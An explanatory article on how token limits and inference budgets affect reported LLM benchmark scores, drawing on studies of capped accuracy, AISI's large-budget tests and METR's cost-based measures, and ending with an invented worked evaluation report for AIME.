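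*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters at five token limits from 2,048 to 16,384, on problems that include AIME 2025 and 2026. These caps allow comparisons at roughly equal arithmetic, such as the 8-billion-parameter model at 4,096 tokens against the 4-billion one at 8,192. The study's purpose was to compare two training methods, CARE and GRPO, at all three sizes. CARE mostly matched or beat GRPO under tight caps, and its advantage tended to shrink as the caps rose. The measured effect of a cap on a given model size therefore depends partly on the training method.

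In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) controlled training much more closely. They used 106 versions of small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, all trained on one dataset. To equalise computation, they gave smaller models more attempts at each task. With a budget of 140 billion operations per token, for example, a model with 700 million parameters gets 100 attempts and one with 70 million gets 1,000.

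When the researchers included the computation used for these attempts, the best choice for a given training budget was a much smaller model trained on much more text than under the usual rule. But they counted a task as solved if any attempt was right, whereas an AIME candidate submits one answer. The tasks were also short and simple enough for models with under a billion parameters to solve. The study shows how to compare model sizes at equal computation, but we can't tell from its results whether an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with 35,000 tokens would beat a 70-billion-parameter one with 4,000.

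## Reading and reporting a capped score

Suppose an evaluator reports that Model C scored 67% on the AIME under a cap of 16,000 tokens per question. That figure describes one model on these questions, under that cap and the other settings the evaluator chose. With twice the tokens, the model might score 68% or 85%. The other 33% could be wrong answers, unfinished answers or answers that the scoring program failed to read.

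*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) tested GPT-5 at medium effort on binary addition problems of different sizes. Between 3% and 25% of the responses ran out of tokens, depending on the input format, and the researchers counted these as wrong. This happened most often at intermediate sizes, so in three of the four formats accuracy didn't fall steadily as the problems grew. Leaving out the unfinished responses would have raised accuracy at those sizes by up to 58 percentage points. Someone who saw only the scores might have looked for a weakness specific to medium-sized sums.

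The share of unfinished responses is the first thing to check when a score is low. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a cap of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of responses and accuracy was 51.6%. A cap of 512 tokens cut off 3.0% and accuracy was 92.0%. If a score is low even though almost every response finished, the cause is more likely the model, the prompt or the scoring program than the cap.

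Some unfinished responses are stuck in a loop. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 31 of 45,000 responses reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and at least 25 of those ended in exact repetition. An empty answer can come from a refusal rather than the token limit. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding, lists responses that hit the cap, empty answers and refusals separately, and six of the nine empty results for Fable 5 were safety refusals.

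### AISI's larger budgets

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) is the most thorough study of what tests with small token budgets miss. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Input, output and reasoning tokens all counted towards the budget. When the text in a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue.

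| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

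The researchers also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests. One was a set of 71 short hacking challenges with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the other was a long simulated attack called The Last Ones with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

The gain from extra tokens depends heavily on the starting budget. In a later blog post, AISI reported an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper's figures of 1.3 and 0.3 points start from the top of the usual range, where the models had already made most of their gains. Reports of a gain from extra tokens should therefore give both the starting and final budgets.

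The scoring was also more generous than an exam's. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the submissions after the first added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A student allowed to keep submitting answers until one was right would also score higher, so these results don't show how much a longer time limit would improve a single answer. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain because each of the 12 problems is worth more than eight points.

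To judge whether a score had levelled off, the researchers compared it with the score at half the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is the gain in score, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counted as a plateau. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens but were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million.

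### Why newer models gained more

Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. The researchers split the improvement into the share of tasks a model solved in at least two runs (reach), how often it solved those tasks (reliability) and how few output tokens it needed (efficiency). Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

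This partly explains the larger gains. An older model that can't solve a hard problem at any token limit gains nothing from extra tokens, while a newer model that can solve it may need most of them. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than scores for the others.

A capped score also depends on how the evaluator divides the budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models averaged 41.7% with 5 million tokens in one long run, and 60.6% when the same tokens were split among ten runs and a question counted as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models scored lower with the split budget.

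### Task length at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI also uses its cybersecurity challenges to estimate the length of tasks that models can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In its July post, AISI reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

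The horizon grows with the token budget because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, was not completed by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens. A token cap on AIME answers has a similar effect on the hardest problems.

The budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at a limit of 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the doubling time is 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter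 than 4.7 months, probably because they cover only recent models. These estimates come from narrow cybersecurity tasks, and other skills may improve at different rates.

### The case for a fixed limit

Fixed limits can still be useful. A customer who needs an answer within a minute, or can spend only ten cents on it, learns little from a score at 10 million tokens. Scores at low budgets also matter for safety, since they show what people without much money could do with a model.

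Testing models with large token budgets is expensive. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 on an average run and less than $60 on the most expensive one. Five runs of each of the 71 hacking challenges would therefore cost about $3,550 per model. The main experiment in AISI's paper needed nearly 24,000 runs, which few evaluators could afford to repeat for every new model.

A token limit can make a comparison possible. According to an AISI post that METR quotes, success rates without the cap of 2.5 million tokens were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. If every model gets the same limit, an evaluator can also compare a new model with last year's knowing that neither had a larger allowance.

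These arguments apply when readers know the limit. Of the 61 published sources the AISI researchers checked for the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit.

### Short answers and tight caps

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* found in September 2026 that how well a model holds up under a cap depends more on its brevity than on its accuracy without one. The table gives the scores of the study's six models on 1,288 competition maths problems, ordered by how much each model wrote without a cap. The capped scores come from saved responses.

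| Model | Average tokens, no cap | No cap | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 31.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 27.7% | 7.6% |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
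| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 40.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 7.8% | 0.1% |

Qwen-3.6-Plus had the highest score without a cap and the lowest at every cap. Gemini-3-Flash, which wrote about a quarter as much, lost only one point under the 16,000-token cap.

Shorter responses have a clear link with higher scores at the looser caps, but average length predicts scores poorly at the tightest ones. Step-Flash wrote more than any model except Qwen-3.6-Plus, yet it came first at 2,000 and 1,000 tokens. It averaged 31,432 tokens on AIME problems and only 4,502 on the easier MATH-500, so a few very long responses raised its average while many short ones fit under the cap. Uncapped accuracy could also predict little here, because the six uncapped scores were within five points of each other.

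The average also obscures the AIME results, because only 30 of the problems came from that exam. Qwen-3.6-Plus's accuracy on those problems fell from 90% without a cap to 10% with a cap of 16,000 tokens. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* advises evaluators to name the test whenever they report how many responses a cap cut off. The same advice applies to reporting accuracy.

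### The allowance and what the model uses

In the same study of brevity, a reader can easily confuse a cap with average use. According to its summary, the study's own small models can beat Gemini-3.1-Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets". One of them, based on Qwen-8B, scored 62.7% with an average of 1,476 tokens, and Gemini scored 54.4% with 1,586. But the small model could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, while Gemini's average of 2,020 on the AIME suggests that its limit was only about 2,048. If so, the two models had similar average use but different limits, and Gemini's score mostly measures how much it could finish within its limit. Gemini-3-Flash scored 35.1% in the same comparison and 91.4% without a cap.

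Models with equal token allowances may not use equal numbers of tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, from October 2026, describes its limits as "maximum allowances, not matched realized costs", and reports tokens and dollars alongside accuracy. In its tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could use up to 524,288 tokens per maths problem with each of two methods. It scored 86.7% at an average cost of 17.6 cents when it made three attempts and then chose one, and 80.0% at 9.6 cents when it criticised and revised a single answer. The first method solved only four more of the 60 problems but cost nearly twice as much.

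A larger allowance can also lower a score for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. On programming problems, the five cheaper models in that study scored 8.6 points lower on average with three attempts and a step to choose among them than with one attempt. In many cases, the choosing step returned nothing usable. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost. An evaluator should therefore report both the cap and what happens when a step fails.

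### Thinking level and choice of model

Many published comparisons run each model at only one thinking level, but another level could change the ranking. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) measured this effect in *GIM*, using 820 problems that combine several kinds of everyday reasoning. They reported results for 22 models and tested 11 models at more than one level.

They scored ability in logits, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same amount. For several models, moving from the lowest thinking level to the highest added between 0.6 and 0.9 logits. On a typical question that a model gets right half the time, that would raise its chance to between 65% and 71%. The gap between neighbouring families of leading models was about the same or smaller, so the choice of thinking level can matter as much as the choice of model. The benefit shrinks at the highest levels,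 and GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from the final increase.

Patel and colleagues treated truncated and empty responses as missing, not wrong. At its highest level, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable response 2.3% of the time, enough to lower its raw average below that of the next level down. Their statistical method put the two levels back in order. It also accounts for each question's difficulty, which makes it safer than simply dropping the unfinished questions. Treating these responses as missing suits their purpose because they attribute the failures to the service and not to the model, but it would be the wrong rule for a cap that stands in for a time limit.

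### When scores keep rising

A score at one fixed budget is less useful when larger budgets keep raising the score. In its July 2026 note, METR describes several alternatives but does not recommend any one as best in general.

Take two invented models:

| Spending per task | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 45% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 60% | 55% |

A test with a budget of $10 would rank D and E as equal. The evaluator could instead report how many points each model gains from a tenfold increase in spending, which is 10 for D and 5 for E, or the cost of reaching a target score. Reaching 55% costs $100 for E and about $32 for D, if D's score rises smoothly between the points in the table. This cost is undefined for a model that never reaches the target. Reporting the score where the curve flattens wouldn't help here, because neither curve has flattened.

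An evaluator who has results from people can also find the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a person given the same money. METR calls this the expenditure horizon. If a person scored 30% for $1, 45% for $10 and 70% for $100, both models would outscore the person at $10 but not at $100, so their horizons would lie between those two budgets. The measure has no finite value if the model outscores the person at every budget.

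An evaluator can work out most of these measures from Brown's preferred plot of score against resources. The points on the plot can come from one long run or from a separate run for each budget, but METR warns that the two methods are comparable only if the model's work doesn't depend on the budget it expects. Applying lower caps to saved responses therefore shows what a model would do under hidden caps, not announced ones.

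### A worked report

The evaluator ran Model C ten times on each of the 30 AIME questions from 2026, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, then applied lower caps to the 300 saved responses. All the numbers are invented.

| Cap | Finished | Right | Capped accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 60 | 57 | 19% | 8–31% |
| 8,000 | 135 | 126 | 42% | 27–57% |
| **16,000** | **225** | **201** | **67%** | **54–80%** |
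| 32,000 | 276 | 234 | 78% | 65–90% |
| 64,000 | 294 | 243 | 81% | 69–92% |

The rest of the report fits in a second table.

| Item | Entry for Model C | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Format and settings | One question per prompt, medium effort, no tools | That the model divided its tokens across a whole paper, or would score the same at every effort level |
| Cap and how the evaluator chose it | 16,000 tokens per question for every model, after a pilot on the 2025 exam in which it cut off 5% to 40% of responses, depending on the model | That 16,000 tokens is the equivalent of 12 minutes for a student |
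| What counted | Hidden reasoning and answer, but not the prompt | That the limit matches another test's 16,000 tokens, which may include input or leave out reasoning |
| Announced? | No | That the score shows how the model works under time pressure |
| Scoring rule | Hard cut, with unfinished answers wrong | That the model had a chance to guess when it ran out |
| Share finished | 75% at the main cap | That every lost mark was a mistake in maths |
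| Accuracy at several caps | First table | That 67% is the best the model can do, or that its rank would be the same at every cap |
| Intervals | From resampling the 30 questions | That a model a few points ahead must be better |
| Tokens used | 9,550 on average at the main cap | That each answer cost 16,000 tokens |
| Seconds and hardware | Median of 92 seconds and at most 162, at about 100 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip with 16-bit weights | That the cap guarantees the same wait on another service |

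The saved responses also show why the model lost marks. At 16,000 tokens, 99 of the 300 responses earned nothing. Of these, 24 had finished with a wrong answer and 75 were still running. With up to 64,000 tokens, 42 of those 75 reached the right answer, 27 a wrong one, and 6 still had not finished. The 16,000-token cap therefore accounts for 42 of the 99 lost marks.

Even the largest cap doesn't give the model's best score. Accuracy rose by 3 points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. That is 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens by AISI's formula, well above AISI's threshold for a plateau.

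The intervals are wide because there are only 30 questions. Treating the 300 responses as independent would give an interval of about 62% to 72% at the main cap, which is too narrow because ten attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. *GlyphBench* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions with all their attempts. To compare Model C with another model, the evaluator should resample the same questions for both and calculate an interval for the difference. Two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ reliably if one does a little better on most questions.
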